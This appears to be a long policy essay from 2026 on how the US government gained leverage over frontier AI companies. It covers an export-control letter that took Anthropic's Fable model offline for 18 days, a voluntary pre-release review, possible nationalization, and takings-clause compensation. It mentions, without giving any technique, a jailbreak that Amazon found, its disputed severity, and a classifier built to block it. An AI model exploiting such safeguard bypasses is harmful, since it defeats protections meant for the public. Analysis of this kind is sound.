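The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

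The bureau usually changes these rules in public, but it can also privately send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and it takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific buyers in China.

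If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. This is known as a *deemed export*. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting them to India, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident.

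### Whether using a hosted model is an export

People who use a hosted model send it prompts over the internet and receive answers, but not the model's weights, the numbers that would let them run their own copy. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether export law could cover the weights, the model's answers or any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers never receive the weights. Some of the model's answers could also count as technology, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

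The government's claim is weakest if it rests on access alone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the underlying technology. In 2016 the bureau explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

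The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. A court might consider distillation more serious because it is easier. Even so, the risk would better justify limits on suspicious accounts than a ban on use by all foreigners.

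The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was also weak because it cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to people of every nationality. It also cited a broader power to put interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation. The order looks vulnerable as applied to ordinary customers, but it ended before the courts could settle the question.

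### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and met no objection.

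On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, told officials it had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not comply, and the Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

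The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to switch both models off for everyone.

US officials may well have wanted to block Fable for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they used export law to do so, knowing Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. The 1 p.m. demand supports this, since it would have taken the models away from Americans too. The same method may work less well next time. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can identify its foreign users could keep serving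 Americans during an export order. But officials might then issue such orders more readily, because fewer Americans would complain.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

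Anthropic stood to benefit from these findings, but they are specific enough for others to check, and they suggest that this jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model. They don't show that Fable was safe. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and officials who had learned of a bypass two days after release could reasonably worry about the next one.

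### The talks and what Anthropic conceded

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's clearest concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had said the behaviour was routine defensive work, so it made its product somewhat worse to stop something it did not consider dangerous.

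Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff, research teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint testing and research.
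- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

It's hard to say how much of this was new. Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. It also stood to gain from the shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks that it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, and Amazon's jailbreak would score low on that criterion. If officials accepted the scale, Anthropic would have a strong argument against another shutdown on similar grounds.

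### What the shutdown cost

The direct cost to Anthropic is uncertain. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built products around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the company could not sell its best product for 18 days and still had to pay for its staff and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic had also just filed to list its shares, and that investors might worry about a company whose models the government could turn off at will. The listing still went ahead in November and set a record.

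Waiting also hurt the government. American companies and agencies had lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Both sides therefore had reason to settle quickly, but Anthropic was probably under more pressure because it was losing sales every day.

Foreign customers could do little to protect themselves. Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It alleged that its business had suffered significantly because its Canadian teams had lost access. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so a court probably had little left to order.

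The damage to American standing abroad may last longer than the shutdown did. HSF Kramer warned that an abrupt change in American policy might cut off businesses outside the United States from tools they depend on. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, thought the restrictions could help Chinese companies win in foreign markets. Nobody has measured this effect, and foreign customers who want the best model still have few alternatives. But if the order leads many foreign governments to pay for a second supplier, the next American cut-off will hurt them less.

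### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The executive order expressly creates no mandatory licence or approval before release.

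Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends with release to the trusted partners, and that the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. The public release may therefore come later than day 31. Companies did win a shorter period while officials were drafting the order. Press reports described an earlier plan for 90 days, and the cut to 30 helped overcome the industry's doubts.

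On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this and that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

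| | Executive order | Export order on Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Voluntary framework | Licence requirement in a private letter | Government request |
| Who could use the model | The government, then trusted partners | No foreign nationals; in practice, nobody | Partners whose names the government had |
| Length | Up to 30 days for the government; no limit on the partner stage | 18 days | 12 days until reported approval |

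*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) observes that the government's handling of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that it had not simply singled Anthropic out. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an ultimatum three days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody knows whether Washington would have used export law against it.

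### When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

A company can legally refuse to join a voluntary review, but refusing may be too risky. Suppose the review would delay a launch and cost the company $100 million, while an export order would cost it $1 billion. If refusing raises the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points, accepting has the lower expected cost. Every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, so officials don't have to mention export law for companies to consider this risk.

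The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument and says OpenAI certainly took note of how Anthropic was treated. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published *What Should Be Done* (2026), likewise regards the voluntary programme as a compulsory approval system. An administration official came close to confirming this the day after the shutdown, telling Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

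The June events fit this argument imperfectly. Anthropic received the order after refusing to withdraw a model already on sale, not after refusing an early review, and it had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. Other developers therefore learned that it is dangerous to refuse an urgent White House request, which could be a request for early access. OpenAI's motives are also unclear. Altman's disappointment shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but it may have given way to protect its Pentagon contract or its good relations with Washington, or because it took the security concerns seriously.

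Defenders of the government's approach can argue that the risks were real. Models at this level can find and exploit serious software flaws, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. This is a good argument for giving the government some power to stop a release, which Anthropic supports as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. But a real danger also makes the review more compulsory in practice. Officials who believe a model is dangerous have their own reason to issue an export order, so developers can't dismiss the threat as a bluff.

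Companies also kept the right to sue, though it protects them much less against a short order than against one that could last for years. Courts had already blocked much of what the government did to Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, and *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that they would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. But Anthropic's first court victory in the Pentagon case came 17 days after it filed its lawsuit. The export controls lasted 18 days, so an equally fast win would have ended them at most about a day early.

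A lawsuit is also a poor answer to an informal request. OpenAI had no order to challenge, and if it had refused in order to get one, it would have risked the losses it was trying to avoid. HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperation may work better than litigation. That is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the courts never decide what export law allows and the threat stays just as strong. So although the review is legally voluntary, it is probably close to compulsory for a company about to launch a model with strong cyber capabilities.

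### What vague powers do to a bargain

When the law is vague, officials can use threats to back many demands. The executive order does not define a "trusted partner" or set public criteria for choosing one. An official could ask a company to delay a launch, change its safeguards or drop a customer, and the company could not point to a rule that forbids the request. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly favour one political party or demand changes to what a model says. It has no example of this, but outsiders would struggle to detect such conduct.

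Vague powers also make compliance less attractive, because a company can't be sure that complying will protect it from an export order. Suppose again that an order would cost $1 billion, and that a company that ignores officials faces a 30% chance of one. If a published rule fully protected companies that complied, complying would be worth up to $300 million. If a compliant company still faced a 20% chance of an order, complying would be worth only up to $100 million. A government with vague powers can therefore ask for more things but should expect companies to give up less for each.

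Anthropic's experience before the order suggests that complying did little to protect it. OpenAI did better, agreeing to the request and getting approval within two weeks. A third developer would struggle to learn much from these cases because it can't see what either company promised in private. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

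Vague powers can lead the government to do more damage than it needs to. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted process for judging the risks of a frontier model and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so officials turn to emergency export controls and private pressure. In the case of Amazon's report, for example, Anthropic eventually responded with a better filter. The government might have got that filter without a worldwide shutdown if both sides had already agreed on how to rate a jailbreak and how long a company has to fix it.

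### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the review framework around 1 August and has not published it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House went over the details with industry on 4 August and would share them only with participating companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out. A large developer can therefore prepare a launch to fit rules that a smaller one has to guess at.

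The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, filed a declaration in support. Later that month Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement on it with the administration, which still refused to hand over the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

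In a letter of 30 October, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list. One record is the AI framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority and is withholding partly as confidential legal advice. The government argues that disclosing the records could gravely damage national security or reveal companies' confidential information.

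In the other 28 records, all emails except one letter, the government told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The records run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September. The government was therefore clearing individual customers before the framework existed and for weeks after completing it. It said it took the names from customer lists that companies submitted, so it seems that companies propose partners and the government approves them.

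In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a lot to bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the framework does prevent sharing, an allied government that wants early access to an American model will have to bargain with Washington as well as the company.

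## The threat of nationalization

In June 2026, US officials decided who could use Anthropic's newest models, but Anthropic's shareholders still owned the company and its executives still ran it. Nationalization would take the company away from them. No government has nationalized a frontier AI company, and a seizure in the next year or two looks unlikely. The possibility could still affect negotiations if the owners stood to lose enough.

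### From regulation to seizure

A government can control an AI company in several ways without owning it. The mildest is to regulate it like an electricity company, which stays privately owned but has to serve everyone on fair terms and may need approval for its prices. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, quotes a Vanderbilt policy group that wants such rules alongside publicly owned cloud computing, data and models. A public lab would take nothing from private owners, but it would improve the government's fallback position because the government could then supply its own AI.

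Officials can also direct a company that stays private. For example, they might decide when it releases a model, who may use it, or which work gets its chips first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which the US government uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power for its own project that no private company can train a frontier model. According to the paper, a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but experts disagree about whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

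In a full seizure, the state takes a company's shares, or takes its assets and leaves the shareholders with an empty company. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats this as the most extreme of many forms of state control and argues that who decides on a model's release matters more than who owns the company.

### The soft nationalization argument

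*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gradually take control of frontier AI companies for national security reasons and would take ownership only as a last resort. It listed 13 sets of measures that officials might combine, several of which have since come into use.

| Measure in the essay | Position in early December 2026 |
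| --- | --- |
| Monitoring companies | Early government access to new models, voluntary but hard to refuse |
| Limiting customers | A temporary ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models; officials clear early users |
| Limiting release | Fable offline for 18 days; a restricted launch for GPT-5.6 |
| Controlling staff | A temporary ban on access to the two models for Anthropic's foreign employees |
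| Buying shares | Stakes in other industries; talks with AI companies |
| Managing companies directly | None known |
| Limiting research and training | None known |

The essay was right about the gradual approach and national security as the main reason. It also predicted that Washington would not slow AI development without an agreement that included China, and so far officials have restricted who can use models without limiting training. Its political prediction, that the American belief in private competition would hold officials back, was less accurate. By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

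Another prediction, that the government could nearly always get what it needed by combining measures, has a mixed record. The Pentagon found suppliers that accepted its terms, but it did not get Claude without restrictions, and a court blocked its broadest penalties.

The argument is easy to confirm because almost any new rule can count as a step towards state control. A stricter test is whether officials now make decisions that managers would normally make. The June events meet this test, since companies normally choose their own launch dates and customers. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way, which seems fair for models with strong cyber capabilities but not yet for the rest of the companies' work.

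The trend also might not hold in a crisis. If a president became convinced that AI far beyond human ability was months away, the cost and legal difficulty of nationalization might seem minor. The Cairo Review names four events that could push the US government towards tougher measures: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a large training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

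### The argument over ownership in 2026

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies without paying for them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy owners and cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate is a stronger reason for strict public control of dangerous work than for public ownership, because a state project could run the same risk with less outside scrutiny.

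In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against government ownership of AI companies and against "soft" nationalization, by which he means public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. If the government co-owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and competition would no longer sort good ideas from bad. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

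David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in early June that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system. After the export order later that month, he sided with the government against Anthropic, so he seems to object more to state ownership than to state control.

Sam Altman has been more open to nationalization than most executives. According to Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March that it had long seemed to him that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) were a government project. He added that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", so he risked little by saying it.

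### Authority from Congress

Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. The act once included a power to take property, and that power was still in force when the Supreme Court decided the leading case on presidential seizures.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won less than eight weeks after the order.

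In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Neither his role as commander in chief nor any statute gave him that power, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants during strikes. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of the Defense Production Act, whose procedure they called too cumbersome for the crisis. But Black added that Congress itself could authorize "the taking of private property for public use", so the case limits who can order a nationalization without ruling it out.

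Congress let the act's seizure power lapse in 1953, so Ackerman's plan would need a new law. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets this language as contingency planning.

Two other laws still allow seizures in narrower cases. The first lets the president place orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 3816*). If the supplier refuses, the president can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it (govinfo). The second applies in war or when war is imminent, and covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the military (US Code, CustomsMobile).

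Both laws fit factories better than AI companies. A data centre could count as a facility, but it isn't clear that a model is an article or material, and Anthropic does not make Claude exclusively for the military. A special military version would fit better. The condition of war or imminent war may be easier to meet, since the appeals court that refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April treated the country as being at war. Even if the government met these conditions, it would get to run a plant but would not get the company's shares.

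A court can also reverse the seizure of a steel mill more completely than the seizure of a model. If officials copied a company's weights on the first day of an unlawful seizure, a court could order them eight weeks later to return the data centre and delete the copies, but the company would struggle to verify the deletion.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Justia's *Just Compensation* says courts normally award the market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The payment depends on what the owner loses, even if the property is worth far more to the government. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the government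 bought every share at that price, the owners would lose control of the company but little money.

The government might lose a great deal by nationalizing Anthropic at full price. Suppose the company would be worth 40% less under state ownership because customers and staff would leave. The government would pay $1.3 trillion for a company worth $780 billion and lose $520 billion, while the owners would lose nothing. By Nash's formula, a threat to seize the company at full price would therefore help the owners.

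If courts awarded only half the market value, the owners would lose $650 billion and the government would gain $130 billion. The government would break even by paying $780 billion, or 60% of market value. If it paid less, it would profit from a seizure, and the threat would be credible on financial grounds alone.

Either side may care about more than money. A government might accept a loss of $520 billion to stop a model it considered catastrophic, or to secure one it needed in a war. Founders who care about how the company uses its models would dislike a seizure even if they received full price for their shares, though a pension fund holding the same shares might not mind.

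Late or disputed payment can hurt owners almost as much as a low award. The table shows what $100 of shares would be worth to them on the day of a seizure, assuming the government adds 4% interest a year for delay and investors expect to earn 12% elsewhere.

| Payment | Value to owners | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full market value at once | $100 | $0 |
| Full market value after five years | $69 | $31 |
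| Even chance of full or half value, at once | $75 | $25 |
| Even chance of full or half value, after five years | $52 | $48 |
| Nothing | $0 | $100 |

The government could try to pay less by taking a company's model weights instead of its shares. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are private property under the Takings Clause, and it accepted a scheme in which an arbitrator set their value before anyone could go to court. Frontier weights have no market price, so the company and the government could disagree about their value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

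Courts also don't usually require the government to compensate owners for indirect losses, such as customers who leave because of a seizure. One exception involved a laundry that had to suspend its business when the government took over its plant during the Second World War. The Supreme Court narrowly ruled that the government also had to pay for the customers the laundry lost. An AI company that lost its business during a temporary takeover would rely on that case.

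Musser notes that owners can go uncompensated when the government takes property in response to an emergency. Owners might also get nothing if officials seize property without legal authority, since the Supreme Court noted in the steel case that earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for such seizures.

After a market crash, a government could nationalize AI companies cheaply even if it compensated their owners in full. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalization in that situation, and Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout should mean nationalization. However, the crash would have caused most of the owners' losses, rather than the seizure. Anthropic's record listing makes nationalization after a crash less likely for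 now.

The government may owe no compensation if it controls a company without taking its property. *TakeTok*, a legal article about the TikTok ban, finds little case law on whether a national-security ban on software is a taking, because companies have challenged such bans on other grounds. The Takings Clause therefore gives officials a financial reason to direct AI companies rather than buy them, which probably explains much of the appeal of soft nationalization.

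### What the state would get

Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and others, so a government that seized the company would inherit contracts and bills for that computing, not the chips themselves. To get the chips, it would also have to seize data centres from other companies.

A company's model weights are easier to take, but they lose value quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier company, expects a model taken by force to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter.

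A government that nationalized an AI company would still need its researchers to build the next model. Much of what they know is tacit, jhallard argues, so the government can't seize it. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and chose their employer for its mission, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove restrictions from Claude. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four key researchers leave within a month. The company's valuation then falls, and the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. Security clearances divide the staff, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

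The scenario assumes that almost every step goes badly. The government could pay researchers to stay. Giving 200 of them $50 million each would cost $10 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's market value, though money matters least to people who are already rich. If the government took over every American frontier company at once, researchers who left would have no domestic rival to join. Some might also stay for patriotic reasons during a war. Meta hired leading researchers on enormous pay and still had not caught up by early 2026. This supports jhallard's view that strong teams are hard to assemble, but a government that seized a company would start with a working team.

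Automation may make the staff less important. If AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the weights and chips can build the next model with fewer people. jhallard accepts this and suggests that a government could wait until a company depends on a small group of executives, who are much easier to pressure than hundreds of researchers. Hashim and colleagues mention a report that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development. If that continues, the best practical argument against seizure, that the government would need the staff, will get weaker each year.

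### Coal mines and French industry

The US government has seized private businesses successfully when it wanted them to keep making the same product. In May 1943 it took over the country's coal mines to end a strike. The miners went back to work, though they struck again the same year. The mines could not move and coal did not become outdated, so a short period of state control did little lasting damage. One company, Pewee Coal, waited until 1951 for the Supreme Court to rule that the government owed it compensation for losses during the takeover.

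In 1982, France's new Socialist government nationalized five large industrial groups and most of the private banks, intending to keep them. The Constitutional Council struck down the first version of the law, partly because it paid shareholders too little, so the government had to offer more. Ackerman rejects France's huge payments to shareholders as a model for AI.

The French state put a lot of money into the industrial groups. Several were profitable again by the mid-1980s, and a conservative government began selling them in 1986. But the computer maker Bull, which the state also took over, needed repeated rescues and was losing heavily by the early 1990s. Frontier AI is closer to Bull's business than to coal mining, because foreign rivals keep improving their products while a new owner reorganizes. However, private European computer makers also struggled in those years, so state ownership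 may not have caused Bull's decline.

### How an unlikely seizure affects a bargain

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. In June 2026 he said he had spent six months telling other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized". He urged companies to stop boasting that AI had let them fire workers. In March he had warned that taking people's jobs while refusing to help the military would lead to nationalization. Karp has an interest in giving this warning, since Palantir probably gains when other technology companies accept military work. But his advice shows how the possibility of nationalization can influence companies even if no official threatens it.

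A small chance of seizure can matter because the companies are worth so much. If there were a 1% chance that the government would seize a company worth $1.3 trillion, and late or disputed compensation would cost the owners 40% of its value, or $520 billion, their expected loss would be $5.2 billion. A concession that halved the risk would be worth up to $2.6 billion to them. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic put at risk by keeping its restrictions was worth at most $200 million. On these figures, a concession costing that much would be worth making if it reduced the chance of seizure by about 0.04 percentage points.

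This result depends as much on compensation as on the probability. If the government paid promptly and nearly in full, so that the owners lost only 2%, a 1% risk of nationalization would give them an expected loss of $260 million.

The expected loss gives a company a reason to concede only if conceding makes a seizure less likely. Most of the triggers in the Cairo Review, such as a Chinese breakthrough, are outside a single company's control. Some concessions could raise the risk. A company that builds its models into military operations to please the Pentagon makes the military more dependent on them, which is another trigger. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of seizure from a 0.1% chance, so executives can easily exaggerate the danger or ignore it.

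There is little direct evidence that fear of seizure has changed a deal. Wilkins quotes the podcast host Casey Newton speculating that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon might take pressure off the whole industry. The threat of another export order like the one in June probably influences companies more than the threat of nationalization, because the government did not need Congress to issue that order and could issue another within hours.

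### State direction in China

Chinese officials have less need to threaten AI companies with nationalization because they already have many ways to direct them. The Cairo Review, which calls this "state steering", lists cybersecurity reviews, model registration, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels.

A private Chinese company therefore has a weak fallback from the start. If it refuses an official request, it may lose approvals and computing power, and a court is unlikely to help it, as in the Manus case. Nationalizing the company would add little to the government's power over it and would make the government responsible for running the business.

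Beijing also has reasons to keep the companies private. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the economy. The best Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a state takeover would put all three at risk. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if a company became indispensable while resisting guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if American companies made a dangerous advance. Even then, it predicts that officials would first tighten licensing, demand access to models and embed party officials more deeply in the company.

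Heavy control can make a company worse at AI, which is the main limit on this power. Even though officials in Beijing can stop an engineer from leaving the country for a foreign rival, it is hard for them to make that engineer take risks on new ideas.

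## How fallbacks affect who receives the gains from AI

A government that leaves an AI company in private hands can still ask for a share of its earnings or a say in its decisions. The US government owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, and in 2026 officials and AI companies discussed similar stakes.

The gains from AI go to companies' owners as profit, to governments as tax and other revenue, and to users, who get more value from a model than they pay for it. Some of the gains go to other countries. Suppose users would pay up to $500 billion a year for AI but are charged $200 billion, and serving them costs $150 billion. Users gain $300 billion. The companies make a profit of $50 billion and pay $10.5 billion of that in federal tax, at a rate of 21%. If a third of the users live abroad, other countries get $100 billion of the users' gain.

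### Money and control

The two sides bargain over money, such as revenue, tax breaks and shares, and over control, which includes who may use a model, for what, and when the company releases it. A decision about control can be worth much more to one side than to the other, so both can gain by trading control for money. For example, if early access to a model is worth $3 billion to a government and the resulting delay costs the company $1 billion, both gain if the company grants access in return for $2 billion of tax relief.

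Companies and governments can't settle every dispute about control with money. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in sales to keep two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, so a larger contract would probably not have persuaded it to drop them.

Governments can also influence companies without owning shares in them. *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump publicly urged Nvidia's board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, and that the board did so. It's hard to know how much the president's post mattered. Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials* (2026) covers a clearer case, in which OpenAI adjusted its plans during talks with officials over the summer, while the government held no shares in the company.

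### What a close rival does to the split

In the example from the first section, a deal between a company and a ministry is worth 100 and their fallbacks are 20 and 30, so the company gets 45 and the ministry 55. Now suppose a competitor releases a model that is nearly as good, and the ministry's fallback rises to 70. The surplus falls from 50 to 10 and each side gains 5 over its fallback, so the company gets 25 and the ministry 75. The company's share has fallen by 20 without anyone threatening it, whereas the sanction in the first section reduced its share by only 7.5.

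The result is slightly different if the ministry can use the competitor's model only by ending talks with the first company. Suppose a deal with the competitor would be worth 90 and the competitor's own fallback is also 20. The competitor can then offer the ministry up to 70. The first company has to match that offer, so it keeps 30. It gains 10 over its fallback, which is how much more valuable its model is than the competitor's. If the two models were equally good, neither company could get more than its fallback, and the ministry would take the whole surplus.

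Private customers, like governments, get lower prices when AI companies have close rivals. But in a dispute over control, a rival helps a government only if the rival accepts the terms that the first company refused, as OpenAI seems to have done in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### When governments compete

Competition between governments has the opposite effect. If a second country's offer raises the company's fallback from 20 to 60, the company gets 65 and the first government gets 35. Governments usually bid with tax breaks and cheap land or electricity, which means that much of the company's extra share comes out of public revenue.

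American states have competed for data centres in this way, but Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, report that Ohio and Virginia have moved to reconsider their tax incentives as residents object to the demand for power and water. A state has less reason to bid for a data centre if its voters value it less. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed blocking new data centres until companies agree to pay for their own electricity, grids and water. A national rule like this would help states that want to stop subsidizing those costs, because they would no longer lose projects to states that still subsidized them.

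### Five divisions, agreed or proposed

The table compares two arrangements that the US government has made with chip companies and three proposals for AI companies.

| Arrangement | Public's share | Formal control | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel stake | 9.9% of shares | No board seat; the government votes with the board | In force; court hearing on 10 December 2026 |
| Nvidia's chip sales to China | 15% of revenue, later 25% | Export licensing | 25% import tariff adopted in January 2026 |
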